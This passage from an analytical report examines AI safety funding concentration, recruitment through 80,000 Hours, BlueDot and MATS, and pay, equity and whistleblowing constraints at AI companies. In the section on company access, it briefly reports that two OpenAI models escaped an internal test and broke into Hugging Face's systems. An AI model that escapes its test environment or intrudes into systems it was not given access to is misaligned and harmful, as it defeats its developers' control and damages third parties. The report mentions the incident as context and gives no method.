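Mowshowitz said he had spent far more than the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". He also thinks people do worse work when they must constantly make it look convincing to funders. Anonymous donors support his own writing without conditions, and he recommends that arrangement to others.

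SFF's independence has become harder to judge since 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63.1 million recommended in that year's main round. He also backs Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new scheme for pooling donors' money, so he is now helping to fund the kind of alternative that Habryka said Open Philanthropy had discouraged. Adding these contributions to Coefficient Giving's total raises the share of the 2026 money that depends mainly on one couple from 54% to about 56%.

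SFF divided the money in its 2026 round into tracks and expected $2–4 million to go through the Freedom track, which ended up with $31 million. The funders evidently gave their recommenders' advice a lot of weight. But the chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused "confusion and uncertainty" and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applicants the evaluators had recommended did not get grants.

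The company also said it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. In October SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Funders can reasonably refuse to support someone whose conduct appals them, but other applicants will have noticed that a researcher can lose a grant over public remarks even after SFF has announced it.

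### Too few judges

Coefficient Giving says that staff time, more than money, now limits what it can achieve. According to Manifund's figures, about 140 full-time staff, including support staff, are due to distribute about $1.85 billion in 2026, or $13 million each. More than half of them work for Coefficient Giving, where the 43 grant staff on the AI teams handle an average of about $23 million each.

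Coefficient Giving has difficulty recruiting. Berger wrote that some people it wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and think that work would be about as useful. He was considering offering higher pay. In October 2026, however, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no vacancies and only invited general expressions of interest.

Overworked grantmakers have a reason to make large grants to people they already know. Checking a request for $20 million takes more work than checking one for $100,000, but not 200 times more. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory it has long supported. These may well be excellent grants, but a grantmaker who spends an afternoon on an unknown researcher's strange idea could have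 spent it on a renewal a hundred times larger.

Small-grant funding has also been unstable. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, but its public database lists only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. BlueDot Impact has since taken up many of the smallest requests, partly with money from Coefficient Giving.

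The field could gain many new donors and still rely on the judgment of a few people. Longview is the third-largest funder in Manifund's 2026 column, and Coefficient Giving supported its operations early on. Mowshowitz judges applications for Lightcone Commons as well as SFF. So does Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. Schmidt Sciences' advisory board on AI safety includes the head of the Tactical Opportunities Fund and a former Coefficient Giving strategist. This overlap could arise without anyone planning it, because a small field has few experienced people, but it can lead several funders to share the same assumptions.

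If five funders each have a 20% chance of backing a good but unusual proposal, and they judge it independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five follow the same advisers, the chance stays at 20%, however much money they have.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects. If each of five independent funders has a 5% chance of backing one by mistake, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them will. SFF is especially prone to this mistake because its method lets one enthusiast prevail. In 2026 it set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on grants where people disagree about whether the project would do more good or harm. One of the nine, FAR.AI, is also a grantee.

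Outsiders could correct some of these judgements if they could see them. Manifund publishes proposals and grants on its site. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, which lets it support riskier or confidential projects, according to its appeal *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Confidentiality is useful in some work, such as security, but it limits what critics can learn from the grants.

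### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field seemed about to get a second funder on Open Philanthropy's scale. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for the Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*, the fund started in February and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps $1 billion. The upper figure was about six times what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2024, although the Future Fund also supported other causes.

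Besides taking applications, the Future Fund experimented with giving budgets to outside "regrantors", who could propose grants without persuading a central committee of every detail. The money soon reached very small projects. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in a newsletter, reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Open Philanthropy*, that several projects he had supported through his own small programme later won much larger grants from the fund.

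The fund's central staff were less of a change. Its head, Nick Beckstead, had come from Open Philanthropy, and MacAskill, who had replied to Cremer's post, was an adviser. FTX's fortune was separate from Moskovitz's, but applicants outside the regranting programme still dealt with people who held much the same view of which risks mattered.

On 10 November 2022, as FTX ran out of money to repay its customers, the FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a court later sent Bankman-Fried to prison for fraud.

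Grantees who had not received their money lost it, and those who had could be asked to pay it back. American bankruptcy law lets an estate try to recover some payments made in the two years before a collapse, so a charity could owe money it had already spent. Effective Ventures, the group of charities that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return what it had received from FTX in 2022. Few smaller projects announce that they are closing, so the number that did is hard to estimate.

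FTX's collapse is in one respect a better test of how funders affect a field than MacArthur's departure from nuclear work. MacArthur left after judging its own programme, so its exit might partly reflect the state of the field. FTX failed because of fraud at the exchange, which had nothing to do with how dangerous AI or pandemics were. If researchers' descriptions of risk had changed sharply after November 2022, the loss of funding would have been a plausible cause.

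OpenAI's release of ChatGPT less than three weeks later confounded the test. Public alarm about AI and interest from governments and donors rose so much in 2023 that nobody can separate the effect of losing FTX from the effect of the new technology. The Future Fund had also existed for only nine months, too short for many careers or institutes to form around it.

According to a copy of SFF's home page on Longterm Wiki, its grants fell from $20 million in 2021 to $16 million in 2022 and then rose to $33 million in 2023. Even if the whole 2023 increase had gone to former FTX grantees, it would have covered only 17% of the minimum the Future Fund had planned to spend in a year.

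Open Philanthropy invited applications from projects that had lost FTX money. The projects it rescued came to depend on the funder that FTX was supposed to balance. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he had become fixated on the lack of it once FTX was gone.

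## How people are recruited and trained for AI safety work

Universities teach little about AI safety, so many of the donors who fund AI safety research also pay for career advice, courses and fellowships to find and train people who can do it. These programs now make up a fairly standard route into the field.

### Career advice

Someone interested in AI safety work will probably come across 80,000 Hours early on. William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded it in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a typical career. It gives free advice, runs a podcast and lists jobs. Open Philanthropy has long been one of its main funders. Anyone can use the website without applying.

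80,000 Hours advised its readers on many causes for years, but in March 2025 it decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Bowerman (2025) wrote on the EA Forum that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030 (*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). The version on the organisation's website, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), has "within the next decade", which allows up to five more years. Older articles on other causes remain online.

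A newcomer to the forum, writing in *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, thought 80,000 Hours' pivot to AI might be justified but was wary of "the lack of transparency and input". The newcomer wrote that about 80% of its new podcasts and other material would deal with AGI. Other readers feared that the organisation would lose credibility if AI progress stalled.

80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AI will look wise if AGI arrives by 2030. In the meantime, readers who have not settled on a cause are more likely to choose AI. *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, published by 80,000 Hours, lists nine career paths in AI. Two of them, field-building and grantmaking, consist of creating and funding jobs for others in the field. Pandemic prevention and nuclear weapons appear further down the menu, under "other top paths".

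### An introductory course

The graduate's next step is likely to be a free online course of 25 to 30 hours from BlueDot Impact, which began as reading groups at Cambridge in 2021. BlueDot Impact says it taught 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and more than 10,000 in total by 2026. It has raised $71 million, some of it from Coefficient Giving. Students receive no stipend, but BlueDot has given some of them small grants. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 awards, mostly to participants and discussion leaders, and typically of a few hundred dollars for computing.

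BlueDot Impact's placement figures are hard to reconcile. According to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki, 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, but on its *Technical AI Safety* page BlueDot claims only that hundreds now work on making AI go well. The 25% may describe only graduates who answered a survey, or "impactful roles" may include many jobs outside AI safety.

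The course is also close to an entry requirement for later programmes. In an earlier round, the MATS fellowship asked applicants to know as much as the alignment course then called AI Safety Fundamentals, now part of BlueDot, taught. It required anyone it accepted without that knowledge to take the course before training began. ML4Good (2026), which runs camps of about 20 people, looks for applicants who have taken a first step such as a BlueDot course. Recruits who come this way will have read much the same account of AI's dangers before doing any research of their own.

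### A research fellowship

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the largest of the research fellowships. About 120 fellows at a time spend ten to twelve weeks on a project with a mentor, who may work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year.

The best figures on admission come from an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, published outside MATS's official website. According to its page *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer of 2026. Of these, 804 reached the last stage, mentors ranked 189 as people they would like to take, and 126 (5.7% of applicants) got offers. MATS gives its own acceptance rate as 4–7%. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), one person's guide for career-changers, relays estimates of 3–10% for the selective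 full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote ones and 1.6% for Anthropic's own fellowship.

For the summer of 2026, MATS offered each fellow $15,000 and another $12,000 for computing. For the winter of 2027 it raised these to $19,200 and $24,000, with free housing and food. Much of this money has come from the donors behind Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures gave $3.4 million for two cohorts (*MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, 2024) and another $2.4 million for the same two (*AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, 2024). Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2.3 million for research by fellows in the winter of 2024–25, and $2.3 million in 2025 for AI fellowships at ERA, a similar programme in Cambridge.

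MATS tells applicants that it is philanthropically funded and so has "no financial stake in the AI industry". This applies to MATS itself, but not to its mentors who work for AI companies or to fellows who hope to work for one.

MATS fellows can stay for a further six to twelve months, according to cleverhack. By its own count, MATS says that 75% of the fellows who finished before 2026 now work in what it calls "AI alignment, transparency, and security". It earlier gave a figure of 80% for those who finished before 2025. Former fellows are not easy to track. When MATS surveyed its first four cohorts in 2024, 72 people (46%) replied. According to the unsigned analysis, a 2025 survey reached mainly alumni who were engaged and successful.

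Even an accurate placement rate would not measure how much difference the fellowship made. Someone who beats sixteen other applicants would probably have found good work anyway, and 30% of the alumni who replied to MATS said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list for the summer of 2026, and it could run a fairer test by comparing the later careers of those who never got a place with those of people who did.

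### A post

Graduates may then apply for jobs at non-profits, universities, government institutes or AI companies, or for fellowships that place staff in Congress. They can also start an organization. Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow, runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and says the organization "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". MATS also offers a residency as a next step, lasting six months to two years, for up to 30 people a year. According to cleverhack, it pays between $155,000 and $285,000 a year.

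When a recruit joins a non-profit such as Redwood Research, Coefficient Giving may have helped to pay for the careers website, course and fellowship that led her there, as well as her salary. No one planned to make her dependent on a single donor, and she has a different employer or teacher at each step. But if she came to doubt that AI was dangerous, few people she knows through work would have a reason to welcome her change of mind.

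### What applicants are expected to believe

MATS says it wants people committed to its mission, not merely to a career in AI. For the summer of 2026, it asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis of the results, reports that mentors wanted 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth by score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The top fifth made up about a third of everyone the mentors chose, and the bottom fifth about 9%.

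The score only modestly predicted whether mentors would rank a given applicant. In random pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of this link arose before mentors saw the applications, because applicants with low scores tended to drop out at earlier stages.

This doesn't prove that MATS screens for opinions, since people who match the reference ranking may simply know more or may have taken more care over the whole application. But the score can't distinguish a well-informed sceptic, who has reasons for ranking the risks differently, from an applicant who knows nothing about them. The MATS analysis (2026) recommends keeping the question as a "cheap and effective screen", although the cohort had only just begun and MATS did not yet know whether people with high scores did better research.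 The same analysis gives a reason for caution, because it found that a standard coding test predicted who got into three earlier cohorts but not how well their mentors later rated them.

According to *10.0 process & design questions*, applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation did better than others, while those with references from government or other industries tended to do worse. Applicants who had tried before were also more than twice as likely to attract a mentor as first-time applicants (15.2% against 6.2%).

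MATS also chooses the mentors, and so decides which subjects fellows can study. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have 80. To choose among the mentors, MATS consulted experts with a range of views within the field of AI existential safety. That is a sensible way to judge research, but a critic of the whole field would have no say.

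### The arithmetic of selection

Selection can produce agreement among people entering AI safety work even if none of them change their minds. Suppose that 1,000 people are qualified for the work and 100 of them rate the danger high. If 9% of those 100 apply and 1% of the other 900 do, nine people apply from each group. Half the applicants then rate the danger high before any training, compared with 10% of qualified people.

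In general, if a share p of qualified people hold a view and are r times as likely to apply as everyone else, their share of the applicants is

pr / (pr + 1 − p).

If 10% of people rate the danger high and they are nine times as likely to apply as everyone else, they make up half of the applicants (0.9/1.8). If they were three times as likely to apply, they would make up a quarter. When applicants are evenly split, a programme that accepts those who rate the danger high at twice the rate of the others ends up with an intake in which they are two thirds. If doubters also leave sooner, that share rises further.

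These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured r. But people seldom take a badly defined job to prevent a disaster they think unlikely, so r is surely greater than one. A survey in which most AI safety researchers call the danger serious is therefore weak evidence, like the think tanks' agreement about deterrence. Surveys of engineers at AI companies have the opposite bias, since people who expect a catastrophe may avoid building the technology.

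The high estimate could still be right. The 10% may have reached their view by studying the question more closely than the other 90%. Finding out would require asking people for their estimates before and after a course, and also asking qualified people who never applied. BlueDot could easily do the first, because it teaches thousands of people a year.

### Counting the workforce

One public count from September 2025 put the AI safety workforce at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. The same person had estimated 400 in 2022, which implies growth of about 40% a year. Technical research roughly doubled, from 300 to 600, while policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500.

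The count's author searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. The count covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, so it misses a professor whose group studies the same problems under another name. Readers also pointed out that many Chinese groups were absent.

Some entries are also doubtful. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed with 10 staff, thought the right number was about 18. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25, guessed that a quarter of them did relevant work. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Part of the growth may also come from a more thorough second search.

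The estimate is therefore a better guide to the field's size than to its growth, and the field is small. Twice as many people applied for one summer at MATS as held full-time jobs in the field a year earlier. MATS says it has trained more than 450 researchers. If three quarters of them stayed in the field, they would equal about three tenths of the 2025 workforce, so one programme's admissions considerably influence who works in the field.

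### Counting the papers

Safety research has grown faster than the workforce estimate suggests. With a small grant from BlueDot, researchers used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, by whether its title and abstract concerned AI safety.

| Conference year | Safety share | Number on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
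| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The most common subject was interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, which accounted for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Only nine were about control, which means keeping a model safe even if it is working against its users, and two were about the welfare of AI systems. The boundary of "safety" is vague, so the exact shares depend on the instructions the researchers gave the model that classified the papers.

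Most of these authors did not take the graduate's route. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that the researchers could check were, though the true number is probably somewhat higher because some links are easy to miss. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund was second, with 10.

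For their review *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, followed up the references of influential papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 results. The most common concern in these papers was noise and outliers, for example a classifier that fails when its input is slightly corrupted. The rarest of the eight types of risk was "undesirable behavior", which includes an AI agent that resists correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that safety research continues the older work of engineers who made aircraft and medicines safe, and that treating it as the prevention of extinction may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public and provoke resistance to safety measures.

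Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found such a broad field partly because of how they searched. They looked for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and many people who write about robust classifiers would not say that they work on AI safety. They also left out, as they acknowledge, most preprints and the online forums where people concerned about extinction do much of their writing. Their review supports the claim that research on making AI safe is far wider than the movement around existential risk. It doesn't show how people with salaried AI safety jobs describe the danger, and those people are more likely to have come through BlueDot and MATS.

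### How outsiders see the community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied four of that movement's activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and together tie members' moral convictions to their factual claims. For instance, a forum post can make a scenario familiar, a forecaster can assign it a probability, and a careers adviser can cite that probability to a student, who then enters the field to work on the scenario.

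This is a good description of how a belief can gain authority without new evidence, but it has limits as a criticism. Haas would have expected an epistemic community to share beliefs and a purpose, so the description also fits many groups of experts who turned out to be right. The forums also publish criticism, including Cremer's account of the warnings she received and Habryka's complaints about Open Philanthropy. Prizes can pay for dissent too, as in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund offered money for arguments that would change its estimates of the danger from AI in either direction. Since most safety papers now come from outside the movement, a study of its culture covers a shrinking part of the research.

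AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination, are divided partly by method. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both camps and interviewed 17. Almost everyone thought research on human subjects was valuable, but researchers with a technical focus valued it less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. This gives researchers fewer chances to change each other's minds about which harms matter most. Bo and colleagues also cite Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's account of how the camps treat each other, which ranges from open confrontation, through ignoring each other or working separately side by side, to critical attempts to bridge the divide.

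The survey probably makes relations look better than they are. Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through a conference meant to bring the disciplines together, and researchers who want nothing to do with the other camp are less likely to attend. The survey questions were also about methods, so the answers don't show whether the two camps would estimate the risk of catastrophe differently.

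### The route in China

A Chinese graduate with the same worries would find fewer ways into the field. No Chinese foundation supports AI safety on anything like Coefficient Giving's scale. Since 2017, Chinese law has also required foreign non-profits to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, which makes it hard for American donors to fill the gap. She could take a BlueDot course online, and MATS helps with American visas, but at home most opportunities are at universities, state-backed laboratories and companies. Independent groups such as Concordia AI in Beijing are few and small. The 2025 workforce count lists eight staff at Concordia and about 45 of its 1,100 posts at Chinese organisations, though it missed some groups.

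A Chinese researcher would probably get a post because of her grades and publications in machine learning, and might turn to safety only when a supervisor or a state grant led her there. Conviction should therefore matter less in her selection than it does at MATS. But her dependence on the state would be much stronger than an American researcher's dependence on a foundation, and harder to escape. An American researcher who offends Coefficient Giving can still look for a university or company job, while the Chinese government has power over all of a Chinese researcher's likely employers.

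Agreement between Chinese and Western researchers about a danger would be better evidence that it is real than agreement among MATS alumni, because the two groups entered the field by different routes and have different funders. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and other senior Chinese scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. But the organisers of the meetings that produced these statements invite scientists who are willing to discuss the subject, so the signatories are also a selected group.

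## Safety staff inside AI companies: pay, shares and permission to speak

An American researcher who doesn't want to depend on Coefficient Giving can take a safety job at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models. She will probably earn more there, and she can study models that outsiders never see, but her employer will also sell the technology that worries her.

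### The bargain

Access matters because companies never release some of their most worrying models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated. Researchers at a university or non-profit could study it only if OpenAI let them, and they lack the computing power to train a comparable model.

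AI safety work can also pay far more than academic research. The National Institutes of Health set the minimum pay for a new postdoctoral researcher at about $62,000 in 2025. A MATS residency pays at least twice that, and Berger noted that a safety job at a large AI company can pay millions.

Much of that money comes as shares. Companies usually release, or "vest", shares in stages, and employees who leave early lose the rest. In September 2026 investors were discussing a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic, at which a 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million.

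In return, the employee agrees to keep the company's secrets. Some of this secrecy protects the public, since a researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards shouldn't publish it immediately. But the agreement may also cover evidence that a model is dangerous.

Shares give safety staff a reason to keep quiet, mainly because they would lose their unvested shares if they were dismissed. The risk that a public warning would lower the share price matters much less. If an employee has $3 million in vested shares and $2 million still to vest, a warning that knocked 1% off the share price would cost her $50,000, while dismissal would cost her the $2 million and her salary.

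Anthropic appears to look for people who care less about money. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) quotes an applicant who wrote anonymously on a workplace website. He had said in his job interview that he would be unhappy if the company's stock fell to zero, and he thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Two former employees said the question was not part of the process in their time. The question is also a flawed screen, because an applicant who cares a great deal about money can easily say that he doesn't.

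### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an unusually strict agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested shares, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

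Vested shares are pay that an employee has already earned. Business Insider quoted a California employment lawyer who called a threat to take them back "egregious and unusual". Piper's second article (excerpted in mhlakhani, 2024) quotes a letter that gave departing employees only 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their shares.

It isn't clear how many people signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team that spring, refused, and said he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result.

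Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the day after the first article. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should never have existed, and that he was embarrassed and "did not know this was happening". Piper then published leaked documents that made his denial harder to believe. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' shares at risk. Altman signed the incorporation documents of the company that handled the shares in April 2023. He may have signed them without reading them, so this doesn't prove that he knew, but he had at least approved the arrangement.

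Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and release most of the people already bound by them.

OpenAI may well never have cancelled anyone's shares, but the threat alone could deter former employees from criticising it. A former employee with $3 million in shares who saw a 10% chance of losing them over a critical interview would face an expected loss of $300,000. The clause also made the silence of former employees useless as evidence about OpenAI's safety practices. They could lose millions of dollars by speaking and could not reveal that they had agreed to say nothing, so before May 2024 an outsider might have taken their silence as a sign that the company was careful.

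Anthropic had used similar clauses in some of its exit agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that using them conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against anyone with safety concerns.

### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks were not yet regulated.

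TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’* lists the letter's four demands. The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The last demand went furthest, because it covered employees who made confidential information public after other channels had failed.

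All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee at any of the companies to give his name. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *OpenAI workers warn that AI could cause ‘human extinction’*, he wrote that he had no particular complaint about his employers, but thought any company trying to build AI of this kind must earn public trust. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. A hotline is much less useful to employees worried about the company's leaders than to those who want the company to fix a problem.

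### What California protects

California adopted some of the letter's proposals in September 2025, in a law known as SB 53. Since January 2026, developers of frontier models may not punish certain employees for reporting dangers or use contracts to prevent such reports.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the company has broken the law's other rules. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example because an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.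 Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

These protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They might not cover a contractor, or an engineer who trains models and happens to discover something alarming. They also don't cover disclosures to newspapers or the public. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government, but rushing to build dangerous technology is not illegal, so reporting it may not be protected.

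Staff elsewhere in the country have less protection. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the researcher Alex Turner was still calling for whistleblower protections in a statement for a Senate hearing on rogue AI in autumn 2026.

### The letter of July 2026

Two years after the right-to-warn letter, signing such a letter had become much less risky. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had 1,224 signatories within about a day and more than 1,300 by September. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

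The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development at all companies at once, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared an early version of the list of signatories with the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn. In the figures reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher at all three companies. Anthropic's share may be highest because it recruits people who already worry about AI. People may also sign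 more readily after their chief executive has signed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is not among the OpenAI signatories that Mowshowitz names.

The letter does not mention extinction. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" and objected to their opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed". He argued that if some experts put a bridge's chance of collapse at 2–20% and others put it above 90%, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but thought this was deliberate and wise, because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter.

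If Mowshowitz is right, the letter contains only what more than a thousand employees would agree to, and many of them may privately believe something much stronger. Some expressed stronger views in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that the world was locked in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within about a day the post had over 115 million views.

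Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), and he did not reveal a hidden accident or a broken rule. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them well but kept racing because they trusted no rival to behave better. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity*, 2026). When Wired asked whether the company was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet", as quoted in a hostile article at amuseonx that also discusses the claim that advocacy groups had coordinated his announcement.

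Coxon's testimony is strong evidence about what people inside the companies believe, and weaker evidence about whether they are right. It gains some credibility because he gave up shares by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before the first of them would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still had money at stake, but in a company he was publicly accusing of recklessness.

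Anthropic employees quickly confirmed part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superhuman AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the New York Times' account, one colleague wrote in an internal chat that Coxon had taken "the group chat public".

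California's law would have given Coxon little protection if Anthropic had wanted to punish him. He trained models rather than managing their risks, spoke to the public rather than a regulator, and alleged no specific danger that an investigator could look into.

### Marketing or muting

Sceptics see warnings from AI companies as marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and that appeals to customers and investors. Ghaffary notes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people have often dismissed executives' predictions in this way, or as a bid for regulation that suits the largest companies.

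Some of what companies do fits this. Anthropic has built its reputation on being the careful developer, and that reputation depends on AI being seen as dangerous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, while his company competes to build the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI also supported a letter that put the burden of slowing down on everybody at once.

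The opposite view is that companies discourage employees from warning more strongly. Mowshowitz argues that current staff, especially at Anthropic, face cultural pressure and sometimes lack permission to discuss extinction. He says this is why a set of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research featured mostly former employees. He also says it shows that the marketing theory must be wrong, since no company would censor its own advertising. He gives no source for his claim about pressure, and other evidence of restrictions is patchy. An employee of one AI company wrote in an online discussion that staff can say a fair amount about the risks, but that speaking to the media without permission is a serious matter and that communications departments often insist on editing podcasts.

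Employees may also have kept quiet without being told to. Connor Leahy, whose organisation ControlAI lobbies for regulation, told the New York Times that people had long been scared of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". Outsiders can't tell from a researcher's silence whether she feared looking foolish to colleagues or her manager told her to keep quiet.

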